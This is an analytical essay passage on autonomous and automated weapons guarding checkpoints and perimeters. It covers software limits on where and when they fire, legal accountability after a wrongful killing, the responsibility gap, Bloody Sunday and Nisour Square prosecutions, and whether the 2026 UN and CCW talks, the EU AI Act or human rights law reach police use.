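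To limit where a gun can fire, an officer draws the permitted area on a digital map. The gun's position is fixed, so its radar can locate a target by measuring the target's direction and distance. The software then draws an imaginary line from the target to a point far outside the area and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the target is inside the area, while an even number means it is outside and the trigger locks.

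The limit is only as accurate as the sensors. At 200 metres, a one-degree error in direction shifts the target's measured position by about 3.5 metres, which could be the distance between the road and the pavement outside the school. Anyone with permission to edit the map can remove the limit, and an enemy might defeat a drone's limit by faking the satellite signals that give the drone its position. The software also can't detect that a clinic has opened inside the boundary, or that the guards there have started looking for unpaid fines instead of weapons. Much also depends on who drew the map, since a limit that followed CBP's legal zone would have let the drone fly over Minneapolis.

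The gun's automatic mode needs a digital permit with an expiry date, signed with a secret key held by an official outside the unit. Before starting automatic mode, the software checks the signature and compares the expiry date with a clock. On day 91 of a ninety-day deployment, automatic mode stops working. If the permit expired during an attack, soldiers could still aim and fire the gun by hand.

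If a weapon stops working when its permit expires, someone has to act to continue the deployment, whereas usually someone has to act to end it. The War Powers Resolution is meant to do the same by law, but officials can argue about what "hostilities" means. Such an argument would not reactivate a weapon whose permit had expired. However, whoever holds the signing key can issue a new permit, and someone who can set back the clock may not need one. The software also can't detect whether an official considered a renewal or signed it in a batch with dozens of others. End dates can be extended repeatedly, as in the National Guard's deployment in Washington, which has had at least four.

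The system keeps a log of every alarm, shot and change of settings, with the time and the name of the person responsible. To make tampering visible, it gives each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone alters an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating those codes, so the system should send the latest code each night to an auditor whom the unit does not control.

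A log cannot prevent mission drift unless somebody reads it. It can show that a technician changed a setting from 100 metres to 150, but not that a colonel informally told him to. It also records whatever reason people give, even a false one. In Los Angeles, a log of requests would have repeatedly recorded the word "protection". Logs may be more useful after someone has been hurt, when a court needs to establish who changed what.

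### Who holds the keys?

These controls mainly restrain people who can't change them. They would probably work best against what Siegel called mission shift, in which people on the spot take on a larger task. If the vehicles in Londonderry had carried a map limit, MacLellan could have received an alarm when they passed it, perhaps in time to call them back. But a mission leap starts with political leaders, who can order a technician to redraw the map, so the controls would not have stopped internment in Northern Ireland or the hunt for Aidid.

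An agency could assign one of the required approvals to someone it does not command, such as a judge or a city council. San Francisco's police similarly had to ask elected officials for approval. CBP refused to sign San Clemente's agreement on its tower, which suggests that agencies prefer limits they can change themselves, though one refusal is weak evidence.

Software that enforced a mandate perfectly would also prevent sensible exceptions, such as stopping the arson in Sarajevo in 1996. If a child went missing behind the market, a camera locked to the road could not help find her. The limits should probably be strictest on the use of force and looser on everything else, and a supervisor should be able to make brief exceptions but have to sign for them.

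None of the research on drones compares how far deployments with and without automation went beyond their mandates. A fair comparison would be difficult because agencies probably install towers where they already expect to stay long. If those deployments lasted longer, the towers might not be the cause. Researchers could start with similar stretches of border that received towers in different years, and record each deployment's original tasks, area and planned end date. They would also need records of later changes to settings, which agencies rarely publish.

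## Who answers when a civilian is wrongly harmed?

A log of alarms and settings is most useful after a gun has shot somebody. Suppose the gun at the hypothetical checkpoint kills the man who jogs home in a heavy coat. He had a phone in his hand, and his headphones kept him from hearing the warning. The gun was in automatic mode, with a supervisor watching, and was set to fire at anyone who scored at least 70 points. The man scored 80, including 15 points for bulky clothing that the supplier had added in an update eight days earlier. Under the old software he would have scored 65, and the gun would not have fired.

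His family could look to five people or bodies for an answer. The law differs between countries, so this is only the usual pattern.

| Who | What a court would have to find | Under which law | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | She had time to stop the gun and was grossly careless, or worse, in letting it fire | Criminal or military law | A recording of her screen and controls |
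| Commander | He took a risk that no reasonable officer would take, or ignored earlier errors | Manslaughter or neglect of duty; rarely, the law on war crimes | The order to use automatic mode, and past reports of false alarms |
| Official who approved the gun | He knew that it had failed its tests, or signed without looking | Mostly the rules on misconduct by officials | Test results, the signed review, any waiver |
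| Supplier | The gun was defective, or the supplier hid a danger, and this caused the death | Civil law on negligence and faulty products | The specification, the software's version history, warnings to the army |
| State | The killing was unnecessary, the army planned badly, or nobody investigated properly | Human rights law or the law of armed conflict | All of these, and the plan for the checkpoint |

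The supervisor is the easiest person to find. If she had aimed and fired the gun herself, prosecutors could charge her with murder, and the case would depend on whether she honestly believed that the man was attacking. Because she only watched, they would have to prove that she had a duty to press the stop button and time to press it, and that her failure was bad enough to be a crime. The case is weak if the recording shows that she had four seconds, especially since people readily trust a machine's advice when they can't check it. It is much stronger if she missed the chance to intervene because she was watching a football match instead of supervising the gun.

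The official who approved the gun is further removed from the harm, because he commanded nobody at the checkpoint and may have approved it for an empty border. Approving a weapon that later kills the wrong person is not a crime in itself, so prosecutors would need evidence of something worse, such as his signing a test report he knew to be false. The Pentagon's directive requires several senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon, which leaves a better record but allows each of them to say he relied on the others. The official is more likely to face a hostile hearing in parliament than a trial.

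### What should the captain have known?

International law has a rule called command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, makes a military commander guilty of his subordinates' crimes under four conditions.

1. Forces under his effective control committed a crime that the International Criminal Court can try.
2. The crime resulted from his failure to control them properly.
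3. He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
4. He did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent it, stop it or report it.

Ministers, company managers and other civilian superiors face a narrower test than military commanders. Under the text quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Never asking what his guards were doing might therefore protect a manager from liability, though it would not protect a colonel.

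The captain at the checkpoint would probably escape liability too. The first condition requires a crime, but a gun can't intend one, and the supervisor thought the man was an attacker. The court also tries only the gravest international crimes, which don't include a mistaken shooting by guards in peacetime.

The third condition fits badly for a different reason. Suppose tests show that the gun fires at one harmless person in a million, and 3,000 people pass each day. On any one day, the chance that it fires at someone harmless is 0.3 per cent, so the captain can fairly say he had no reason to expect a wrongful shooting that evening. Over a ninety-day deployment, the chance is about 24 per cent. He should have known that the gun might well kill an innocent person during the deployment, but not that it was "about to". Article 28 was written for soldiers, who often give warning of what they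 will do, such as threats, drunkenness or an earlier beating that nobody punished.

Lawyers already disagree about the phrase "should have known". Under customary law, a commander must at least have had some information that put him on notice. Article 28 goes further, and critics object that it allows a commander to be convicted of a deliberate crime because he was careless. Stretching it to cover a machine's errors would strengthen that objection.

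A prosecutor might do better to ignore Article 28 and charge the captain for his own act of switching on automatic mode in an inhabited street. Ordinary manslaughter law can often punish gross carelessness even if nobody else committed a crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law also notes, under *duty of commanders*, that a commander can break the law of war without committing a war crime. The case against the captain would be stronger if he had received reports of 40 false alarms last month and still left the gun on automatic. If the gun had never made a mistake before, he might have done nothing criminal.

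This is harder to prove when time passes between a commander authorising a system and the system attacking. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with military cyber operations, the commander can use this gap to disclaim knowledge of what the system did. At the checkpoint, the update arrived during that gap. If nobody told the captain about it, he had approved only the earlier version of the gun, which would not have harmed the man.

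### Can the family sue the supplier?

The family might prefer to sue for damages, because a civil court usually has to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. In the United States, they would struggle to sue the government, so the supplier may be the only defendant left. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims arising from officials' discretionary choices, combat in wartime or events abroad.

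Suppliers have their own defence, from the Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a training crash. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, which the government's contract had required. Under the court's test, a supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of the equipment's dangers.

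At the checkpoint, the result would depend on who chose the 15 points for bulky clothing. If the army asked only for a gun that stops attackers, the supplier chose the points itself and the defence would probably fail. The defence would also generally fail if the gun were a stock model. But if an army engineer approved the points in writing after the supplier had warned that winter coats would cause more false alarms, the supplier would probably not be liable. The government would still be immune, so the family might get nothing. The defence does at least give suppliers a reason to write down what they know.

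Some lower courts had gone much further and blocked almost every combat-related claim against contractors working under military command. The US Supreme Court rejected this approach by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). Winston Hencely, an American soldier, sued the American company Fluor after he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan. The bomber, a Taliban operative, worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors. The army concluded that Fluor had let him take tools he didn't need and walk around unescorted for nearly an hour, against the base's rules. The justices held that federal law does not shield a contractor from a claim over conduct the government "neither ordered nor authorized", but they did not decide whether Fluor was negligent.

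In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that Fluor would blame the army, which had known of the bomber's Taliban past when it cleared him to work there. Fluor's lawyers might then demand sensitive documents and question commanders, and a jury would end up judging wartime decisions. The maker of the checkpoint gun would surely blame the army too, arguing that the captain had used it in a street where nobody had tested it. Such a lawsuit is a real burden on an army, but it may also be the only way for a family to find out what the captain knew.

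### What does the state owe?

Responsibility is easiest to assign to the state. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, anything done by an organ of the state, such as its army, counts as the state's own act. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues, it makes no difference who or what carried out the attack, so a government can't excuse itself by blaming the software. The acts of private guards can also count as the state's if the law gives the guards powers that normally belong to the state.

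The family still has to show that the state broke a rule. Under law-enforcement rules this should be fairly easy, since the man threatened nobody and the army had planned to rely on an autonomous gun to identify threats. Under conduct-of-hostilities rules, an honest mistake after proper precautions may be lawful. In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations of the law of war, which she calls "war torts", even when no individual has committed a crime.

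It is often harder to find a court that will hear a claim than a rule that supports it. Europeans can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, but people in much of the world have no equivalent, and a foreign family may need its own government to press the claim. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead, without admitting liability. No court tried anyone in the crew. A state may also hold all the evidence of its own responsibility and, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes, disclose none of it at home.

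### The responsibility gap

Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups list an "erosion of accountability" among the dangers of autonomous weapons. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a stronger version of this worry. He argued that it is fair to blame a machine's maker or user because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote or can foresee. Blaming the maker or user would then be unfair, and the machine can't be blamed either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

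Robert Sparrow, one of the philosophers behind the minotaur argument, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He claims that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for each wrongful death, and then rules out everyone who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and a truly autonomous weapon's choices are not theirs. The commander did not pick the target, so punishing him for it would be unjust. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to control fully but can't fairly be held fully responsible themselves. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

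The argument doesn't apply well to the gun at the checkpoint, which adds up points from a list. Anyone with the list could have worked out in a minute that a jogger in a heavy coat would score 80. The argument applies better to software that learned its weights from examples. Even then, an army can freeze the software before using it and measure how often it makes mistakes.

That possibility supports the most direct reply, that commanders are responsible for the risks they accept. A man who lets a savage dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if he couldn't know which child it would bite. Similarly, the captain is responsible for exposing 3,000 people a day to the gun, even though he couldn't predict whom it would shoot. *Meaningful human command* (2023) builds on this idea by proposing "advance control directives", in which commanders set out beforehand how an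 autonomous weapon should act, so that an identifiable person remains accountable for it.

I find nothing in this reply that covers every case, though.

If the risk was tiny and there were good reasons for taking it, the captain did nothing wrong, even though the man died. His death may be an accident, like one caused by a well-maintained ambulance. Whether it should count as an accident depends on who set the acceptable risk, and the people who walk past the gun had no say in setting it.

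Another reply is that "responsibility" covers several different things. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps: there may be nobody who deserves punishment, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who has to justify it to the public, or nobody who felt obliged to prevent the harm. The distinction is helpful because the remedies differ. The jogger's widow could learn from a good log why he died, even if no one goes to prison. She might still learn nothing about the 15 points if the supervisor were convicted.

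Others reply that an organisation can be held responsible when no individual can. No single person at the checkpoint decided to kill a jogger, but the army bought the gun, accepted the update without telling the captain and gave the supervisor four seconds. An army can pay compensation, apologise and change its procedures, but it can't go to prison, and the taxpayers who fund the compensation may include the victim's family. It is also often legally exempt. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter act, courts can convict an organisation for grossly bad management, but the act exempts military combat and much police work against terrorism and disorder.

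The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will fall on no one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the blame fell on operators who had been working with confusing instruments.

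A death in Arizona in 2018 followed this pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, after its software had repeatedly reclassified her. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who according to police had been watching a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching, alone, a car that nearly always drove itself. The supervisor at the checkpoint would be in the same position.

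### One prosecution for Bloody Sunday

The responsibility gap would matter less if courts could not reliably hold human shooters to account either. On Bloody Sunday in 1972, paratroopers shot their victims in daylight, in front of hundreds of witnesses. Castanet's *British ex-soldier acquitted of murder and attempted murder charges* reports that only one soldier has ever faced charges over the killings. A judge in Belfast acquitted him in October 2025.

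The man, known as Soldier F, was accused of murdering James Wray and William McKinney and of five attempted murders in Glenfada Park North, a courtyard in the Bogside. According to the Judicial Communications Office's official summary of the judgment, *Court Finds Solder F Not Guilty* (2025), Judge Patrick Lynch was satisfied that soldiers had fired at unarmed civilians from 50 metres or less, that they had intended to kill, and that they had not acted in self-defence. He said that those responsible "should hang their heads in shame". But prosecutors could not establish whose bullets had hit whom, and the law has no concept of "collective guilt".

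The case against Soldier F rested on what two comrades, Soldiers G and H, had said in 1972 and at later inquiries. G was dead and H refused to testify, so the defence could not question either. Both had lied under oath. On the prosecution's own case, both were as guilty as F, and their claims of self-defence would look better if he had fired too. The military police had also compared the soldiers' statements and raised contradictions with them. H first placed his shooting in a different part of the Bogside, then changed his account. Judge Lynch concluded that the evidence fell well short of proof.

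The prosecution could not use F's own statements against him. The army compelled soldiers to make statements in 1972 without a caution or a lawyer, so courts will not admit those statements against the men who made them. Before witnesses spoke to the Saville inquiry, the attorney general promised not to use their evidence against them unless they lied. That promise probably helped the inquiry find out what happened, but it made convictions harder. In January 2026 prosecutors confirmed that they would not charge eight former soldiers with giving false evidence. They said much of the material the inquiry had relied on would be inadmissible, according to The Independent's *Eight veterans investigated over Bloody Sunday evidence will not be prosecuted*.

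The inquiry also applied a test like "should have known" when it asked whether officers had realised, or should have realised, that their soldiers were shooting without justification. Major Loden, who commanded Support Company, had not realised this. Saville and colleagues thought that was reasonable because he believed his men were under attack and he could not see their targets. By the time he told them to fire only at targets they had identified, all the casualties had been hit. A gun that fires within seconds of an alarm would give a captain even less time to realise that its fire was unjustified.

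Saville and colleagues criticised Colonel Wilford partly because, given the danger he himself saw, sending soldiers into the Bogside created a significant risk that army gunfire would hit bystanders. They based this criticism on what he expected when he gave the order, not on what his soldiers then did. This is close to the view that commanders answer for the risks they accept, although an inquiry can criticise an officer on much less than a criminal court needs to convict him.

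The facts can sometimes be established even after fifty years. *Finding the Truth After Fifty Years* (Uppal, 2026) describes a coroner's findings, given in April 2026, on the killing of five people in another shooting from the conflict. Prosecutions may become rarer still. *UK MPs vote to continue progress of Northern Ireland Troubles legacy legislation* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports a government amendment that would give the UK's attorney general the final say on them. The government says its approach would reduce duplicate investigations. A committee of Irish legislators objects that the attorney general's role raises questions about whether decisions to prosecute would be independent (Sherlock, *Irish Government should oppose aspects of UK Troubles Bill, committee says*). The bill was before the House of Lords in November.

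### Convictions and pardons after Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, who were protecting State Department staff, opened fire at Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad, killing at least 14 Iraqi civilians and wounding at least 17. A 2019 trial-court opinion, *United States v. Slatten* (Counsel Stack), describes how Nicholas Slatten shot a medical student, Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, and others in the convoy then fired machine guns and grenades into the traffic. The guards said they had acted in self-defence.

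Iraq could not try the contractors, because an order from the American occupation authority had given them immunity from Iraqi courts. American jurisdiction was also in doubt, because the law that lets US courts try contractors for crimes abroad covered those supporting the Defense Department's mission, and these men worked for the State Department. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the law did cover them.

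As in Belfast, promises made to witnesses hindered the prosecution. Hours after the shooting, State Department investigators told one of Slatten's teammates that they would not use his words against him if he was honest. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Slatten*, he then said that he had shot the driver of a white Kia, the killing for which prosecutors later charged Slatten. Slatten's first jury, which convicted him of murder and three other guards of manslaughter, never heard those statements. The appeals court ruled that it should have and threw out his murder conviction. His second trial ended without a verdict, and a third jury convicted him in December 2018.

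President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020. UN News (2020) reports that the head of a UN working group on mercenaries called the pardons "an affront to justice". Blackwater settled lawsuits with victims and their families, but no court convicted the company of the killings. The case shows that courts can convict private guards when investigators and prosecutors persist for more than a decade, but that a president can easily undo that work.

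### Is this a new gap?

These cases are famous partly because things went wrong, so they can't show how often courts fail. They do show that having a human fire the weapon does little to guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. Nobody is in prison for Bloody Sunday or Nisour Square, and nobody stood trial for killing Esequiel Hernández in Texas.

Automation could improve one part of accountability, the tracing of individual shots. Prosecutors in Belfast could not prove which soldier had fired which shot. An automated gun's log could presumably show which shots it fired, and investigators could obtain it without promising anyone immunity. This is an inference, though, and a log held only by the unit under investigation would be little better as evidence than the statements the military police collected in 1972.

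Automation makes it harder to establish that anyone committed a crime. Judge Lynch was sure that murders had taken place but lacked proof of who was guilty. At the checkpoint, everyone would know which gun had killed the jogger, but there might have been no murder, because no one intended to kill a harmless man or even knew he was there. The supplier could point to the army's specification, the captain to the official's approval, and the official to the supplier's tests. Palantir gave a similar answer after the strike on the school in Minab, when it said it was not responsible for the data in its system.

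Automation seems to add a new gap in criminal responsibility to the old gap in enforcement. The new gap is widest for autonomous weapons, because a person still decides to fire a remotely operated gun and a person still acts on the advice of decision-support software, though both can blame the information on their screens.

An army could narrow the gap in responsibility by requiring one named officer to accept a stated error rate before anyone switches on automatic mode, and again after each update. This is fair only if the officer understands what he is signing and can refuse. The captain at the checkpoint lacked that understanding because nobody had told him about the coats. Without both conditions, the army is only deciding in advance who will take the blame. The state could also pay victims without making them prove fault, which would matter more to most families than an argument about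 Article 28.

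## Do international limits on autonomous weapons reach policing?

Most governments say they want new international rules on autonomous weapons, but they are writing those rules for war, so an automatic gun guarding a road in peacetime would mostly not be covered. A ban that did cover such guns might keep them off the streets, whereas courts and compensation can respond only after someone has been harmed.

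### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to apply force against people (allAfrica, 2026). It wants restrictions on the rest. In a paper for this year's talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers, which are military regardless of what they are doing at the time. A house becomes a military objective only because of its location or use, so an autonomous weapon could not attack one under this proposal. The ICRC's 2021 position also suggested limiting how long such weapons run and how much ground they cover, requiring a supervisor who can step in, and allowing their use only where no civilians are present.

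Applied to the systems that guard perimeters, the proposal gives these results.

| System | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun towers on the Gaza fence | Untouched | Soldiers aim and fire |
| Launcher in Hebron | Untouched | Soldiers choose the targets |
| SGR-A1 in Korea | Untouched, if its maker is right | A soldier has to fire it |
| Crane-mounted guns in Gaza | Untouched if soldiers fire them, otherwise banned | Their targets are people |
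| C-RAM in Baghdad | Restricted | It fires at rockets and drones, but over a crowded city |
| Checkpoint gun with an automatic mode | Banned | Its design lets it target people, even when the mode is off |
| Gun that fires at any car that fails to slow down | Banned in effect | A car is not military by nature, and it has a driver |
| Border towers, gunshot alerts, targeting software | Untouched | They have no weapon of their own |

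The proposal would leave nearly all the systems that guard civilian areas today unchanged, because people still fire the guns. It would not help the family in Gaza City that has stopped using its living room. It would mainly stop armies from adding an automatic mode to guns already on their towers.

The ICRC's suggestion to limit autonomous weapons to places without civilians fits air defence badly. C-RAM is in Baghdad to protect people from rockets, and a strict reading would forbid it, even though it is the only gun discussed here with a good case for automation. The ICRC offered this limit as an example, so negotiators could make an exception for weapons that intercept incoming fire.

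### What the experts agreed in September

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the subjects of the treaty's protocols, the add-on agreements that contain the specific rules. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its final report by consensus. The official date of adoption is 4 September 2026, but the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock", according to a United Nations transcript.

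The report calls for human control and judgment, and for restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

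Governments confirmed much of this a week later. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Brazil regrets the loss of reliability, predictability and traceability, and Austria complains that a few delegations proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair had made some cuts himself. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he dropped one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

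The most alarming reported deletion is harder to confirm. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian negotiators had removed a requirement for a human to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch, Brazil and Cuba each listed what the text had lost, but none mentioned this requirement. Panama came closest, regretting the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice. Requiring a human to verify every target would also have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons, because a weapon that needs such a check isn't autonomous. The deleted clause was probably weaker than reported.

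A less noticed change in wording matters more for policing. On 1 September, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft clause on complying "with applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). The phrase left room for human rights law. When the chair presented the final report a week later, he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch says this confines the text to the law of war. That may be slightly too strong, since many lawyers think human rights law also applies during armed conflict. Under either reading, the text does not cover police weapons in a city at peace.

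The draft had also required that only a human change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, which would have helped prevent mission drift. France later listed subjects missing from the report, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters.

### A large vote and a small mandate

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the convention's members to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those that abstained. The new text was a significant advance on a UN General Assembly resolution from the previous December, which had asked only for work on the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". But it was still about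 weapons in conflict, so the 163 votes don't show support for limits on the police.

The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block what all the others want. Its review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and by midweek 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, while campaigners and the ICRC wanted a treaty within a year. Members reached a deal at 4.30 a.m. on 21 November. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that supporters of a treaty had softened their positions because they feared leaving without an agreement.

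Under the deal, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons, then recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Diplomats can probably do much the same work under either word, but "elaborate" makes it easier to stop short of a treaty.

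### Why some states resist a treaty

Press accounts differ on who resisted. Swiss radio named the United States and Russia. Two EU diplomats quoted by Politico added Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Government statements from September support part of the longer list. Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Britain, South Korea and Japan asked for a process everyone could accept, which is compatible with quiet resistance but doesn't prove it. None of the four voted against the October resolution.

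Russia said that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. It accepted that humans should keep control but wanted each state to decide how.

The United States was milder in public. It asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that the United States preferred something like guidelines because it thinks the law of war already provides a framework. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over six months.

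Israel argued in earlier rounds of the talks that existing law was enough and that these weapons might spare civilians. Its vote in October suggests that it still holds this view.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general law leaves each government to interpret it alone. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand wanted lasting common obligations. Supporters have the better argument on clarity. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians but does not specify how often a machine may mistake a jogger for an attacker. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" judgment is no more precise.

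Singapore raised the best objection, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. This is a serious problem in war, because an army that gives up a useful weapon may have to fight one that kept it.

### Where the convention stops

The convention's first article sets its scope. The 1980 version covered occupied territory and wars between states. A 2001 amendment, which applies only to states that have accepted it, added civil wars but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), tied the definition of an autonomous weapon to that scope, but put the link in square brackets, which usually means that states have not yet agreed on it.

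So the international limits now under discussion do not reach ordinary policing. If states adopted the ICRC's ban as a protocol, an army could not use the automatic checkpoint gun against people on the road during a civil war. Once the war ended, the protocol would no longer stop anyone from using it, even though the road would be safer and there would be less reason to shoot anybody.

Occupied territory is a partial exception. Soldiers in Hebron mostly do police work, but the convention covers occupation, so a ban could apply to an autonomous gun there. It would bind only states that accepted the protocol, and Israel voted against negotiating one. A ban on "lethal" weapons also might not cover a launcher that fired sponge-tipped bullets by itself.

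States can change the default exclusion of riots, because another paragraph of the same article lets any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 set its own scope. The experts could therefore draft a protocol that applied in peacetime, but they would have to exceed their mandate, which mentions only the law of war.

States have agreed to broader limits before. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use anti-personnel mines, which are very simple autonomous weapons, "under any circumstances", and that includes policing. Governments negotiated the treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, after talks within the convention had produced weaker rules. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and both Koreas never joined. Five European countries near Russia have recently left because of the threat of invasion, not because their police needed mines.

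### The European Union's opposite gap

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has almost the reverse scope. Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses them. If police later use a military system for law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

Once its rules on high-risk systems take effect, the Act will cover much of the technology used to monitor perimeters. Software that detects people for border control is on the high-risk list, so its suppliers will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and imminent threats to life. The high-risk list has no entry for weapons. Whether a police gun that picked out people would count as high-risk might depend on how its software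 recognised them.

An autonomous gun at an army checkpoint in a European town at peace could fall outside both the weapons convention and the AI Act. The convention would not apply because there would be no armed conflict, and the government could argue that the Act did not apply because the gun served only national security. A court might reject that argument, but the gun would probably have been in use for some time by then.

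### What human rights law already covers

Human rights law applies in peacetime and has no exemption for software. A gun that fires because software gave someone a score of 80 would almost certainly be unlawful under the rules on police use of force, since no human has judged the danger that person poses.

The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has gone further. In 2018 it said that states should not deploy autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to respect the right to life. In 2020 it added that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons could use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention. This is the closest thing to an international ban on autonomous weapons in policing, and it gets much less attention than the talks in Geneva.

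The committee's comments interpret a binding treaty but are not themselves binding on states. They also don't require a government to inspect a gun's software before buying the gun, or prevent a company from selling such a weapon. The United States and Israel deny that the treaty applies to what they do outside their own territory. The International Court of Justice rejected Israel's view in a 2004 advisory opinion. The dispute affects whether people in Hebron and Gaza can rely on the treaty's protection. Enforcement usually depends on a family bringing a case after someone has been killed.

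### Should a treaty cover the police?

In its 2025 report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch made its fullest case for extending international limits to law enforcement. It argued that these weapons threaten the rights to life, privacy and peaceful assembly. They threaten privacy because a machine that picks out people needs a lot of surveillance data, and assembly because people may stay home if autonomous weapons are stationed where they would gather. Amnesty International has long objected that talks about lethal weapons in war neglect both policing and weapons meant to injure rather than kill.

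Some American police forces have also received robots from a programme that passes on surplus military equipment. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned before the November conference that weapons which target people could become more accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. A rule that covered only the conduct of armies would do little to prevent that.

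Campaigners have not always pressed the point. Human Rights Watch said in its September statement that a ban on systems that target people, and references to human rights law, could "wait for negotiations". Deferring them was sensible if negotiations were about to start, but the November conference declined to start them.

One objection to including police in a treaty is that it might weaken existing limits on their use of force. Police are already allowed to use lethal force only as a last resort, which is stricter than anything the experts are likely to agree on. If a treaty regulated autonomous weapons for both soldiers and police, a government could claim that any gun that met its conditions was lawful for police to use. I find this persuasive against extending all the rules to policing, but much less so against extending only the ban on weapons that target people, with a sentence preserving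 stricter human rights rules.

A ban on such guns would help even if human rights law already forbids them, because an official could apply it before signing a contract, without having to guess what a court might decide about a future shooting. Others would say that the existing law makes a ban unnecessary. Their argument resembles the American one about war, though it is stronger here because the existing rule is so strict. A ban would still take very little away from the police, who could keep their cameras, alerts and remotely operated robots.

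Singapore's objection also applies much less to policing. Armies worry about giving up a weapon that a rival keeps, but a police force is no worse off if a neighbouring country's police have autonomous guns. A country could therefore ban these guns for its own police and private guards now, without waiting for Russia to agree or for the experts to report in 2028.
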